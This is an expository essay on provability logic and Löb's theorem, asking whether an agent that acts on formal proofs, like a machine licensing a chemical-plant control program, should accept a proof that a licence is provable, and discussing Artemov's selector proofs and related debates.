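# Believing what has been proved rather than what is provable: reflective consistency in agents that reason by formal proof

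## Agents that act on formal proofs

In the theory of artificial agents, some researchers study an agent that takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, a statement that permits the action. Real agents seldom work this way, but the design lets researchers analyze exactly how the agent reasons, including about itself and about other agents of the same kind. Such an agent can treat a statement as settled only when it holds a proof of it, or as soon as it knows that a proof exists. "Believe what has been proved, not what is provable" describes the first, stricter policy. The phrase has no established author, and more than one formal principle fits it.

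### Proofs and their code numbers

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms in that language, and everything that follows from the axioms by logic. The set of axioms may be infinite, as long as a mechanical test can determine whether a given sentence is one of them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms govern addition and multiplication of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and include the principle of induction. From here on, T is the theory the agent reasons in, and it contains Peano arithmetic.

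A proof in T is a finite list of sentences. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule such as modus ponens (from φ and "if φ then ψ", conclude ψ), and the last line is the sentence being proved. A short program can always determine whether a list is a valid proof by checking it line by line.

The sentences of T are about numbers, but a proof is a list of sentences. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to code both sentences and lists of sentences as numbers. He gave each symbol a number, coded a string whose symbols have the numbers a, b and c as 2^a × 3^b × 5^c, and coded lists of strings in the same way. Any other coding would do, provided that a machine can carry it out. "This list proves that sentence" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which a machine can decide.

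A formula Proof(n, φ) expresses within T that the number n codes a proof of φ in T. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains that, for each particular n and φ, T proves Proof(n, φ) if n codes a proof of φ and proves the negation if it does not.

The statement □φ is short for "there is an n such that Proof(n, φ)", which means that some proof of φ in T exists. Checking Proof(n, φ) for a particular n always gives an answer, but testing □φ means trying 0, then 1, then 2, and so on, a search that ends if there is a proof and otherwise runs forever. The notation is slightly misleading, because φ looks like a part of □φ when only its code number occurs there. Even if φ is about prime numbers or the behaviour of a program, □φ is about whether a certain list of sentences exists.

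### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

T proves a fair amount about □. Most arguments in this area rely on three facts, which logicians call the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a more complicated set in 1939, and Martin Löb simplified it in the 1950s.

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof of φ has some code number n, T can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of φ, and it follows that such a number exists.
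- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, put one after the other and add ψ as a last line. T can prove that this recipe always works.
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ. If φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. This amounts to carrying out the argument for D1 inside T, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious work.

D1 applies only when T has a proof of φ. It doesn't give the implication φ → □φ, which would mean that φ must have a proof if it is true. Nor do any of the conditions allow us to infer φ from □φ. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows this by replacing "is provable" with "is a sentence of the language of arithmetic". All three conditions still hold trivially, even though 0 = 1 is a sentence of arithmetic and is false. A property of sentences can therefore satisfy D1, D2 and D3 and be worthless as a guide to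 truth. Provability is a better guide because of the quality of the axioms, which the conditions don't address.

Provability logic studies □ as an operator in its own right and leaves out the arithmetic underneath. Its standard system is GL, after Gödel and Löb, with these axioms and rules:

- Every propositional tautology is an axiom. These are the sentences that are true by their form alone, such as "A or not A".
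- □(A → B) → (□A → □B) is an axiom. This is D2 again: provable statements have provable consequences.
- □(□A → A) → □A is an axiom. If T proves "if A is provable, then A", then T proves A.
- From A and A → B, infer B.
- From A, infer □A, provided that A is itself a theorem. This is D1 as a rule, and it does not apply to something that one has merely assumed.

D3 is not on the list because it follows from the rest. The axiom □(□A → A) → □A is the modal form of Löb's theorem, whose proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. The axiom is surprising because it means that T can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can also prove A.

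A theorem that Robert Solovay proved in 1976 justifies the use of GL. It concerns formulas built from letters, the usual connectives and □, where □ means provability in Peano arithmetic. GL proves such a formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. A mechanical procedure decides which formulas GL proves, so it also determines whether Peano arithmetic can prove a proposed general law about provability.

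### Three grades of trustworthiness

A theory T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. The consistency of T is written ¬□(0 = 1), which is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic. T is sound if everything it proves is true of the whole numbers. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency, and a sound theory is consistent because contradictions are not true.

The converse fails. One example is PA⁺, which is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "there is a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic therefore does not refute the new axiom (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that it is consistent), so PA⁺ is consistent too. But the new axiom is false. PA⁺ proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, and it also proves, for each particular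 number, that this number does not. A contradiction would need a single finite proof that ruled out all the numbers at once, and PA⁺ has no such proof.

PA⁺ proves a false existence claim. A statement is Σ1 if it has the form "there is a number with property P", where a machine can check whether a given number has P. A theory is Σ1-sound if it proves no false Σ1 statements. An Encyclopedia.com article, also titled *Provability Logic*, lists Σ1-soundness as one of two conditions under which Solovay's result extends to other theories of arithmetic. Soundness implies Σ1-soundness, which implies consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including false Σ1 ones. A Σ1-sound theory can still prove false statements of more complicated forms.

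Σ1-soundness, the middle grade, is the important one for an agent that acts on proofs, because □φ is itself a Σ1 statement. If T is Σ1-sound and proves □φ, then a proof of φ exists and an exhaustive search will eventually find it. This inference fails for PA⁺. PA⁺ proves that 0 = 1 is provable in Peano arithmetic, and any proof in Peano arithmetic is also a proof in PA⁺. PA⁺ therefore proves that 0 = 1, and hence every sentence, is provable in PA⁺, although no proof of 0 = 1 in PA⁺ exists.

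### The machine M

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine M that reasons in T. He adapts most of his cases from a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. M may perform an action α once it has proved a statement A, the licence for α. For example, α might be switching on the control program of a chemical plant, and A the statement that the program never opens two particular valves at the same time.

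Suppose first that M has a proof of A. The proof is a list of sentences ending with A, and M has checked each line. M switches the program on.

Now suppose that M instead has a proof of □A, a list whose last line is "there is a proof of A". Such a list can be much easier to find than a proof of A. In Weaver's example, M can show quite briefly that a certain algorithm would generate a proof of A, although that proof is astronomically long and M could never finish writing it out. M has then established that the licence is provable without proving the licence itself.

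A proof of A yields a proof of □A, by D1. The reverse step would need □A → A, which, by Löb's theorem, T proves only when it also proves A. So T gives M no general principle for inferring A from □A. Its designers could still program M to act on a proof of □A, which raises the question of whether they should.

There is a good argument for letting M act once it has proved □A, the statement that A is provable in T. People who let a machine run a chemical plant based on proofs in T presumably think that T is sound. If it is, then □A is true, so a proof of A exists and A is true. Making M wait for the full proof would delay it without making the plant safer.

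The argument for waiting for a proof of A is that it relies only on T being consistent. If T proves A and A is false, then the program opens both valves at some step k. T can prove this by tracing the run up to step k, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves A only if A is true, but it may prove □A even when A is false. For example, a machine that reasoned in the defective theory PA⁺ and accepted a proof of □A would switch on any control program, even one that opened both valves at the first step. If the machine required a proof of A instead, it would switch on only programs that never open both valves together.

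This advantage depends on what the licence is about. Let A be the statement that the program eventually shuts a certain valve. This is an existence claim (there is a step at which the valve shuts), and a theory can be consistent and still prove false existence claims. M's designers therefore need to assume that T is Σ1-sound even to rely on a proof of A. The same assumption lets them rely on a proof of □A, because if T is Σ1-sound and proves □A, then A has a proof, and since A is also a Σ1 statement, it is true. In this case the stricter policy makes M slower without giving any extra protection against a bad theory.

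So choosing between the policies partly means choosing how much to assume about T. It is still unclear what M itself can assume, since its designers make the arguments above from outside.

### Reflective consistency

An agent is reflectively consistent if, after examining how it reasons or chooses, it would keep that method and approve a successor that uses it. A successor is an agent that the present agent builds, activates or becomes, and that then acts on its own proofs. People apply the idea to both decision rules and standards of belief, and the requirements for each are rather different.

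A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would not choose to change the rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats a decision theory that recommends switching to another as in some sense inconsistent, and gives causal decision theory as an example. Causal decision theory tells an agent to pick the act with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem, one box holds a thousand dollars, and a second, closed box holds a million if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. The contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses, so a causal agent takes both boxes. But if it could change its decision rule the day before the prediction, it would turn itself into an agent that takes only the closed box.

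A rule is not always flawed if it recommends that an agent rewrite itself. An environment could reward agents for being written in one programming language rather than another, and any rule would then recommend a rewrite. Demski and colleagues therefore assume a "fair" problem, in which an agent's success does not depend on the details of how it thinks. An agent can also pass the test and still approve other designs. For example, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold of expected value will approve a copy of itself, but it will also approve becoming an agent that seeks the best plan, if that change clears the threshold.

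For belief, the test of reflective consistency is whether an agent can endorse its own standard of proof. M treats a statement as settled once T proves it, and can do so without ever asserting that this standard is a good one. To endorse the standard, M would have to hold that what T proves is true, which is a claim about T that M may or may not be able to prove. Keeping a decision rule need not involve any such claim. Under Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another when it does not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. This difference between belief and decision shrinks for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it may need a proof that its reasoning is reliable before it can decide to leave that reasoning in place or reproduce it elsewhere.

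An agent considering a successor has not seen the proofs that the successor will act on, and in general cannot work them out beforehand. Since it cannot check each proof before approving the successor, it has to decide whether knowing that a proof will exist is enough.

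## Three formal versions of the principle

An agent that goes from "φ has a proof" to φ may rely on any of three principles. In rising order of strength, they are:

- The checked-proof principle: for each particular number n, T proves Proof(n, φ) → φ.
- The release rule: having proved □φ, the agent may conclude φ.
- The reflection schema: □φ → φ, asserted as a general law for every sentence φ.

The machine M needs only the checked-proof principle if it waits for a proof of its licence A. If it also acts on a proof of □A, it follows the release rule. The reflection schema covers everything the release rule does, since □φ and □φ → φ together give φ. The schema is also stronger, because it lets an agent reason about proofs that nobody has found and that may not exist.

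### Checking a particular proof

T proves every instance of the checked-proof principle. The argument uses the fact that a machine can check whether a given number n codes a proof of a given sentence φ.

T proves Proof(n, φ) → φ whether or not n codes a proof of φ. If n does code a proof, then φ is a theorem of T, and the conditional follows from its second half. If n does not, then T proves ¬Proof(n, φ) by working through the check, and the conditional follows from the negation of its first half.

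This argument doesn't assume that T is sound or even consistent, so it also works for the defective theory PA⁺. No instance of the principle requires trust in T, because either T already proves φ or T can prove that n doesn't code a proof of φ.

The principle is still useful when another program gives M a number n that supposedly codes a proof of A. M can check n, establish Proof(n, A), and conclude A, no matter where n came from or how reliable its source is.

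Artemov (2026) calls the principle "explicit reflection" in *Provability of Consistency*. Gödel suggested in a 1938 lecture that Peano arithmetic proves it. The lecture was not published until 1995 (Artemov, 2026, *Two Models of Consistency*), and Artemov and Strassen found the result independently in 1992.

### From each number to every number

T can also carry out the argument by cases for an arbitrary number x. Reason inside T, and let x be any number.

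- If x codes a proof of φ, then □φ. Adding a line to that proof gives a proof of the conditional, so □(Proof(x, φ) → φ).
- If x does not code a proof of φ, then a finite calculation shows this, and the calculation can serve as a proof in T. So □¬Proof(x, φ), and again □(Proof(x, φ) → φ).

The second case uses the fact that T proves, as a general statement, that it can verify every true result of such a calculation. Logicians call this provable Σ1-completeness, and D3 is a special case of it. The conclusion is that T proves:

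for every x, □(Proof(x, φ) → φ).

Here "for every x" stands outside the box. The statement means that each of infinitely many sentences, one for each number, has a proof. These proofs may all be different, and there may be no limit on their length.

Moving "for every x" inside the box gives □(for every x, Proof(x, φ) → φ), which means that one finite proof covers all the numbers. Since x does not occur in φ, "for every x, if x codes a proof of φ, then φ" is equivalent to "if some x codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ. The new statement is therefore □(□φ → φ), which has an instance of the reflection schema inside the box.

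T had better not allow this move in general. By the GL axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ, it would lead straight to □φ, and φ was an arbitrary sentence. T would therefore prove that 0 = 1 is provable in T, which no Σ1-sound theory does. (PA⁺ does allow the move, but only because it already proves that every sentence is provable in PA⁺.)

It helps to work through the case where φ is 0 = 1. Because T refutes 0 = 1, the conditional Proof(x, 0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to ¬Proof(x, 0 = 1). The general result becomes:

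for every x, □¬Proof(x, 0 = 1).

In words, T proves of each number that it is provably not a proof of 0 = 1. But if T is consistent, it does not prove "for every x, ¬Proof(x, 0 = 1)", which states that T is consistent.

The boxed result is not evidence that T is consistent, though it can look as if T has almost proved its own consistency. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), an exchange on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list by the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck, shows that the result also holds for inconsistent theories. A fairly weak theory of arithmetic proves it about every theory that contains some very basic arithmetic, whether or not that theory is consistent. One of Heck's examples is Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Some numbers do code proofs of 0 = 1 in that theory, but because the theory proves every sentence, it also proves, of each of those numbers,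 that the number codes no such proof.

In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) notes that any consistent T remains consistent after adding the axiom "T is inconsistent" together with all the statements "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. When T is Peano arithmetic, the resulting theory is PA⁺, which proves all of these statements about individual numbers without needing them as axioms.

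Such theories can be consistent because Peano arithmetic has non-standard models. A model is a structure in which all the axioms are true, and the non-standard ones contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In a model of Grobner's theory, the element that supposedly codes a proof of 0 = 1 is one of these extra elements, so it doesn't correspond to any finite list of sentences.

### Releasing a statement from the box

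The release rule looks very similar to the reflection schema, but an agent may use the rule only after it has proved □φ, whereas it can also use the schema when it has merely assumed □φ.

If T had the reflection schema as an axiom, an agent could prove that T is consistent, which T alone cannot do. The agent would assume □(0 = 1) and use the schema to derive 0 = 1. That is absurd, so ¬□(0 = 1). The release rule doesn't allow this argument, because the agent has assumed □(0 = 1) without proving it. D1 goes in the opposite direction, but it too applies only to sentences that have been proved.

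If T is Σ1-sound, then the release rule adds no theorems. In any derivation that uses the rule, every line before the first use is an ordinary theorem of T. So T proves □φ, and since T is Σ1-sound, φ has an ordinary proof in T. Replacing the first use with that proof, and then doing the same for each later use in turn, makes the whole derivation an ordinary proof.

PA⁺ is not Σ1-sound. It proves □(0 = 1), so a single use of the release rule yields 0 = 1. Adding the rule therefore makes this consistent theory inconsistent.

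The rule adds no theorems to a trustworthy theory, but it can make proofs much shorter. Rohit Parikh introduced it in 1971, and *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) calls provability with the rule "fast provability" because of these shorter proofs.

A short construction shows how large the saving can be. Let N be a huge number with a brief description, such as a tower of a thousand 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence φ that is equivalent in T to "no number up to N codes a proof of φ".

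If T is consistent, φ is true. If φ were false, some number up to N would code a proof of φ, and T could verify this and so refute φ as well as prove it. Since φ only concerns numbers up to N, T can prove it by checking them all. Because φ is true, every proof of it has a code number greater than N.

T has a much shorter proof of □φ. If some number up to N codes a proof of φ, then φ is provable. If none does, the exhaustive check would itself be a proof of φ, so φ is still provable. This proof refers to N without checking each number up to it, so its length depends on the description of N, not on N's size. The release rule then gives φ in one more line.

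There is no useful limit on how much shorter a proof of □φ can be than a proof of φ. Let g be any computable function that T can prove always returns a value. By choosing N suitably, we can make the proof of □φ have some code number p while every ordinary proof of φ has a code number greater than g(p). The function g can be exponential, or a tower of exponentials. Weaver's example, in which M can show that its licence has a proof but could never write the proof out, is therefore not far-fetched as a matter of logic. But φ was constructed for this purpose, and licences that people care about may not be like this.

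Fast provability also has its own modal logic, with a second box. Write □ᶠφ for "φ has a proof in T with the release rule". As *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* explains, this is equivalent to saying that one of □φ, □□φ, □□□φ and so on is true. Several laws follow:

- □φ → □ᶠφ, because an ordinary proof is also a fast proof.
- □□φ → □ᶠφ, because an agent that has proved □φ may apply the rule once.
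- □ᶠ□φ → □ᶠφ, because the agent may apply the rule at the end of a fast proof too.

The new box also satisfies the analogues of D1, D2 and D3, so Löb's theorem applies to it as well.

For a Σ1-sound T, □ᶠφ and □φ are true of exactly the same sentences, but T itself cannot prove this. If it could, it would prove □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), because the second law gives □ᶠ(0 = 1) from □□(0 = 1). This has the form □A → A, with □(0 = 1) as A, so by Löb's theorem T would prove □(0 = 1), which a Σ1-sound theory cannot do. An agent with the release rule may therefore be safe and still be unable to prove in T that the rule adds nothing.

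### Naming the proof

The checked-proof principle requires no extra assumptions, but by Löb's theorem a consistent agent cannot prove every instance of the reflection schema. Their wording differs only in that the first refers to a particular proof and the second to the existence of one. Artemov's Logic of Proofs, which he developed in the 1990s from an idea of Gödel's, marks this difference in its notation.

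In place of □φ, the logic has formulas t:φ, which mean "t is a proof of φ". Here t is a term that names a proof or describes how to build one from others. The main principles are:

- t:φ → φ. If t is a proof of φ, then φ.
- s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ). If s proves "if φ then ψ" and t proves φ, then combining them gives a proof of ψ, named s·t.
- t:φ → !t:(t:φ). If t is a proof of φ, then checking it gives a proof of that fact, named !t.

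The principles for s·t and !t are D2 and D3 with the proofs made explicit. The principle t:φ → φ has no counterpart in GL. Its arithmetical meaning is the checked-proof principle, which Peano arithmetic proves.

A self-referential sentence shows why the first principle is harmless. Let δ be equivalent to "t is not a proof of δ", for some particular t. If t were a proof of δ, then δ would be true by the first principle, so t would not be a proof of δ. Therefore t is not a proof of δ. This is equivalent to δ, so we have proved δ. There is no contradiction, because our proof is different from t.

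If the sentence is "this sentence has no proof" rather than "t is not a proof of this sentence", any proof of it contradicts it, not just t. *Proving Unprovability* (Whittle, 2017) uses such a sentence to show that a theory with both the reflection schema and the rule D1 is inconsistent.

Artemov's purpose was to make sense of constructive mathematics. In the constructive interpretation of Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov, a proof of "for every x, F(x)" is a function that turns each number n into a proof of F(n). An agent with such a function could wait for a proof of F(n) whenever a particular n comes up, and would never have to rely on the mere fact that a proof exists.

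### Selector proofs

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, turns this into a notion of proof for an infinite series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. A selector proof in T has two parts. One is a function s, the selector, which computes from each n the code of a proof in T of F(n). The other is an ordinary finite proof in T, the verifier, that the selector always works:

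for every x, Proof(s(x), F(x)).

Artemov argues that mathematicians use such proofs all the time without naming them. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they explain how to compute the product's coefficients for any pair, and then how to prove that the product equals the polynomial with those coefficients. Each pair has its own proof, and there is a general reason the method works.

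A selector proof gives more than a proof of "for every x, □F(x)", from which the agent can infer that T proves a particular F(n) only by assuming that T is Σ1-sound. With a selector proof, the agent computes s(n), and T proves Proof(s(n), F(n)). By the checked-proof principle, T then proves F(n). The agent needs no further assumption, and it has an actual proof of F(n).

Artemov applies the idea to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, with F(n) as "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The natural way to show that a derivation does not end in 0 = 1 is to show that all its lines are true. Tarski proved that no formula of Peano arithmetic defines truth for all its sentences, but Peano arithmetic has partial truth definitions, each of which works for sentences up to some level of complexity. Given a derivation D, the selector finds a truth definition that covers every line of D. It then produces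 a proof that every line is true under this definition and that 0 = 1 is not. So 0 = 1 is not in D. Peano arithmetic proves that this procedure works for every derivation.

On this basis, Artemov claims that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency. Gödel's theorem still holds, so Peano arithmetic does not prove the single sentence ¬□(0 = 1), but Artemov denies that this sentence correctly expresses consistency inside the theory. He argues that for Hilbert, consistency was a claim about each actual derivation, and every derivation has an ordinary number as its code. The sentence "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" also covers the non-standard elements in unintended models. He thinks that logicians replaced Hilbert's claim with a stronger one and then wrongly concluded that consistency is unprovable because the stronger claim is.

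The obvious objection is that this changes what "consistency" means. Heck (2019), in *Forward*, a message on the same mailing list, asked what it could mean to understand the consistency sentence other than under its standard interpretation. Under that interpretation, the variables range only over ordinary numbers, and the sentence means exactly that no derivation ends in 0 = 1. Artemov answers that a question about provability in Peano arithmetic has to take all the models into account, because a sentence is provable only if it is true in every model.

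Heck's reading is a more convincing account of what the sentence means. Unintended models explain why Peano arithmetic can't prove the sentence, but they also explain why it can't prove any other unprovable sentence of the form "for every x, ...", and we don't usually conclude that those sentences fail to mean what they seem to mean. Still, Artemov is right that Peano arithmetic can establish a related, weaker claim in its own way.

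The value of that weaker claim is disputed. Heck's example of Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 as an axiom was originally an objection to Artemov. Artemov replied that Heck had picked out "for every x, □¬Proof(x, 0 = 1)", a statement that Artemov had discussed only to reject it. Heck answered that Artemov's proof was just an informal proof of that same statement.

The selector, which is supposed to make the difference, can also be trivial. One such selector takes x and checks whether it codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. If it does, the selector extends that proof to a proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", which is possible because everything follows from a contradiction. T proves that this selector always succeeds. Artemov and Grobner both describe it and agree that it does not prove consistency, since it would also succeed for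 an inconsistent theory.

Grobner therefore also requires the selector to pick out the finitely many axioms that the derivation uses, take a proof in T that these axioms are consistent, and conclude from that proof that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. He shows that such selectors exist for every theory that extends Peano arithmetic in the same language, and for ZF, the standard axioms of set theory.

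But this requirement does not exclude inconsistent theories either. The formal construction does not assume that T is consistent, so it also works for Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. In that case, T proves the consistency of the chosen axioms only because it proves every statement.

Artemov replies that a consistency proof consists of an informal mathematical argument and its formalization. The informal argument would fail for an inconsistent theory, and the formal version shows only that the argument used no outside assumptions. He adds that the traditional view also depends on informal judgment, because Peano arithmetic can prove some contrived formulas that look like consistency statements, and there is no formal test for dismissing them.

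This is a fair reply to the charge of cheating, but it means that the reassurance comes from the informal argument, which anyone who doubts the axioms of T will also doubt. Artemov accepts something close to this when he writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts T.

There is also a limit on what selector proofs can reach, and the reason for it brings back the release rule. In 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that Peano arithmetic has no selector proof of the consistency of a slightly stronger theory: Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Let □ mean provability in Peano arithmetic. A selector proof would imply that Peano arithmetic proves

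for every x, □¬Proof(x, □(0 = 1)).

We now reason in Peano arithmetic and assume □□(0 = 1), so that some x codes a proof of □(0 = 1). Peano arithmetic proves that x codes this proof, but by the displayed statement it also proves that x does not, so □(0 = 1). Peano arithmetic would thus prove □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1) and, by Löb's theorem, □(0 = 1), which is false.

The trivial selector doesn't work here. It handled a proof of 0 = 1 by deriving everything from it, but a proof of □(0 = 1) shows only that a contradiction is provable. Deriving the contradiction itself would require the release rule.

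Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, describes this as a firm upper limit on Artemov's program, but also finds that selector proofs reach some extensions of Peano arithmetic. Artemov reports a lemma of Gadsby's that shows where selector proofs go beyond ordinary ones. If all the proofs a selector produces use axioms from one finite list W, Peano arithmetic can prove the reflection schema for provability from W, and so can infer "for every x, F(x)" in the usual way. Artemov calls these selector proofs compact. Gödel's theorem rules out a compact proof of consistency, so the selector for consistency must use more and more axioms as the derivations get more complicated.

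Artemov says that his result removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying AI. This seems right for a system that only needs to certify derivations one by one as they come in. But selector proofs add no theorems to Peano arithmetic. In particular, they don't provide a single sentence that covers all derivations at once, so they don't help an agent that needs one.

### Belief as an event in time

The formal statements so far don't mention time. Whether a sentence is provable never changes, but the slogan's "has been proved" suggests an event at a particular moment. In *Languages with Self-Reference II*, a paper on how artificial reasoners could represent knowledge and belief, Perlis (1988) argues that such moments matter. He complains that standard theories treat belief as fixed in a timeless world, with no new information, mistakes or decisions.

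According to Perlis, an agent that reasons about itself does so in layers. It concludes φ, then it concludes that it believes φ, and so on. Most theories combine these layers into one set of conclusions. This can cause trouble, because forming a belief about one's beliefs changes them. In his example, an agent has exactly two beliefs, A and B. If it comes to believe that it has only two beliefs, it then has three, and the new belief is false. The belief "I have at least two beliefs" would have remained true.

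Similarly, the belief "I do not believe β" should disappear when the agent comes to believe β, but a general belief about how its reasoning works might well survive. Perlis calls a theory dynamic if its general beliefs survive such local changes, and static if they don't. He looks for theories that respect the underlying layers but don't represent time in the formal language.

Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin, working with Perlis, added time to the logic. In her step logic, the agent's beliefs belong to numbered steps, and each inference takes a step. An agent that believes φ and φ → ψ at step 5 can believe ψ at step 6. At step 5 it does not yet believe ψ, even though ψ already follows from its beliefs. The agent can also reason about its earlier beliefs. If it did not believe β at step 5, it can conclude at step 6 that it did not believe β at step 5. That conclusion remains true even if the agent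 comes to believe β at step 7, so the agent does not have to retract it.

Now suppose that M derives □A at step 100. M then believes that a proof of A exists but doesn't yet believe A. The statement □A includes no step number, so M can't infer from it when it will find the proof, or whether it ever will. If the proof is too long to write out, M will never reach a step at which it has proved A. This difference between "proved" and "provable" remains even when T is sound, so that there is no risk of believing something false.

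However, the reading in time doesn't show that M should refuse the release rule. A designer could add the rule as another kind of inference, so that if M derived □A at step 100, it would believe A at step 101. Believing □A doesn't by itself make M believe A, so the designer has to decide whether M should move from one to the other.

The steps also don't provide a way around the reflection schema. M can check the proof it recorded at any particular step. But suppose M will eventually work through every proof in T. Then "M proves φ at some step" holds exactly when □φ does, so if M asserted now that any sentence it proves at a later step will be true, it would be asserting the reflection schema.

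## Why the agent cannot assert its own reliability

An agent that could prove the reflection schema would know in advance that everything it goes on to prove is true. In 1955, Martin Löb showed how little of the schema a consistent theory can prove, while working on a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which a consistent theory does not prove. Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, □H. It isn't obvious whether H is true or provable.

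Löb's answer was that T proves H, and he got it from a more general theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. (H qualifies because □H → H is half of its equivalence with □H.)

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Suppose T proves □φ → φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent in T to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Every line below is a theorem of T.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences gives such a ψ for any φ.
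2. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). Apply D1 to line 2.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). Apply D2 to line 3.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). Apply D2 again, to the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □ψ → □□ψ. This is D3.
7. □ψ → □φ. Combine lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
9. □ψ → φ. Combine lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ. Line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □ψ. Apply D1 to line 10.
12. φ. Combine lines 9 and 11.

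Lines 1 to 7 don't depend on the assumption, so they hold for every φ. They show that if ψ is provable, then so is φ. Given a proof of ψ, T could prove that ψ has a proof, and since ψ is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ", T could then prove φ. Line 8 lets T infer φ from "φ is provable", so T can prove "if ψ has a proof, then φ", and therefore ψ. Since ψ now has a proof, φ follows.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ". If the sentence is true, its condition holds, so φ follows. But that is exactly what the sentence says, so it is true, and therefore φ. Since φ could be anything, something is wrong with the notion of truth. With provability in place of truth, the same reasoning stops at line 7, because T cannot in general infer φ from □φ. Adding □φ → φ for a particular φ allows the argument to reach φ.

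T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, as the GL axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Write χ for this axiom. Inside T, suppose □χ and □(□φ → φ). D3 gives □□(□φ → φ), and D2 with □χ then gives □□φ. From this, D2 with □(□φ → φ) gives □φ. So T proves □χ → χ, and by Löb's theorem T proves χ. An agent that reasons in T can therefore work out this limit on its own reasoning.

### The second incompleteness theorem

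Let φ be 0 = 1. T refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, then T proves 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Conversely, Löb's theorem can be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which may make it less mysterious. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then adding ¬φ to T as an axiom gives a consistent theory, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof of φ in T. From ¬φ and □φ → φ, the enlarged theory derives ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the consistency of the enlarged theory, which would therefore prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules that out, so T can prove □φ → φ only if it also proves φ.

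A consistent T also cannot prove, of any sentence, that the sentence has no proof in T. If T proved ¬□φ, it would prove □φ → φ, since a conditional with a false first half is true. Then T would prove φ by Löb's theorem and □φ by D1, which contradicts ¬□φ. If the machine M proves that a control program opens both valves at the first step, M has refuted the licence for switching that program on, but it still can't prove that it will never prove the licence.

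### What the agent can follow and what it can state

The checked-proof principle is unaffected, because Löb's theorem concerns only statements that some proof exists.

By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance □φ → φ of the reflection schema only if it also proves φ. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if 1 + 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 2", because it proves that 1 + 1 = 2, but it does not prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3". The restriction also applies to some true sentences. The strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a statement about colourings of finite sets, is true but has no proof in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that this theorem is true if provable. M can therefore prove only the instances of the schema whose conclusions it could have proved without them.

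The release rule adds no theorems to a Σ1-sound theory. To state this about itself, T would have to prove, for every φ,

□□φ → □φ.

In words, if T proves that φ has a proof, then φ has a proof. This is the reflection schema restricted to claims about provability, with □φ in the place of φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves □□φ → □φ only if it proves □φ. A theory that proves this implication for every φ therefore proves □(0 = 1), and if the theory is also closed under the release rule, it proves 0 = 1.

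The defective theory PA⁺ already proves □φ for every φ, so it proves that its release rule is safe, although using the rule makes it inconsistent. Any consistent theory that proves its own release rule safe must also prove □(0 = 1), so using the rule would make it inconsistent too.

A Σ1-sound agent can therefore follow the release rule, but it cannot state that the rule is safe. This problem does not arise for D1, the step from φ to □φ, because T proves D3, the statement that this step is always available.

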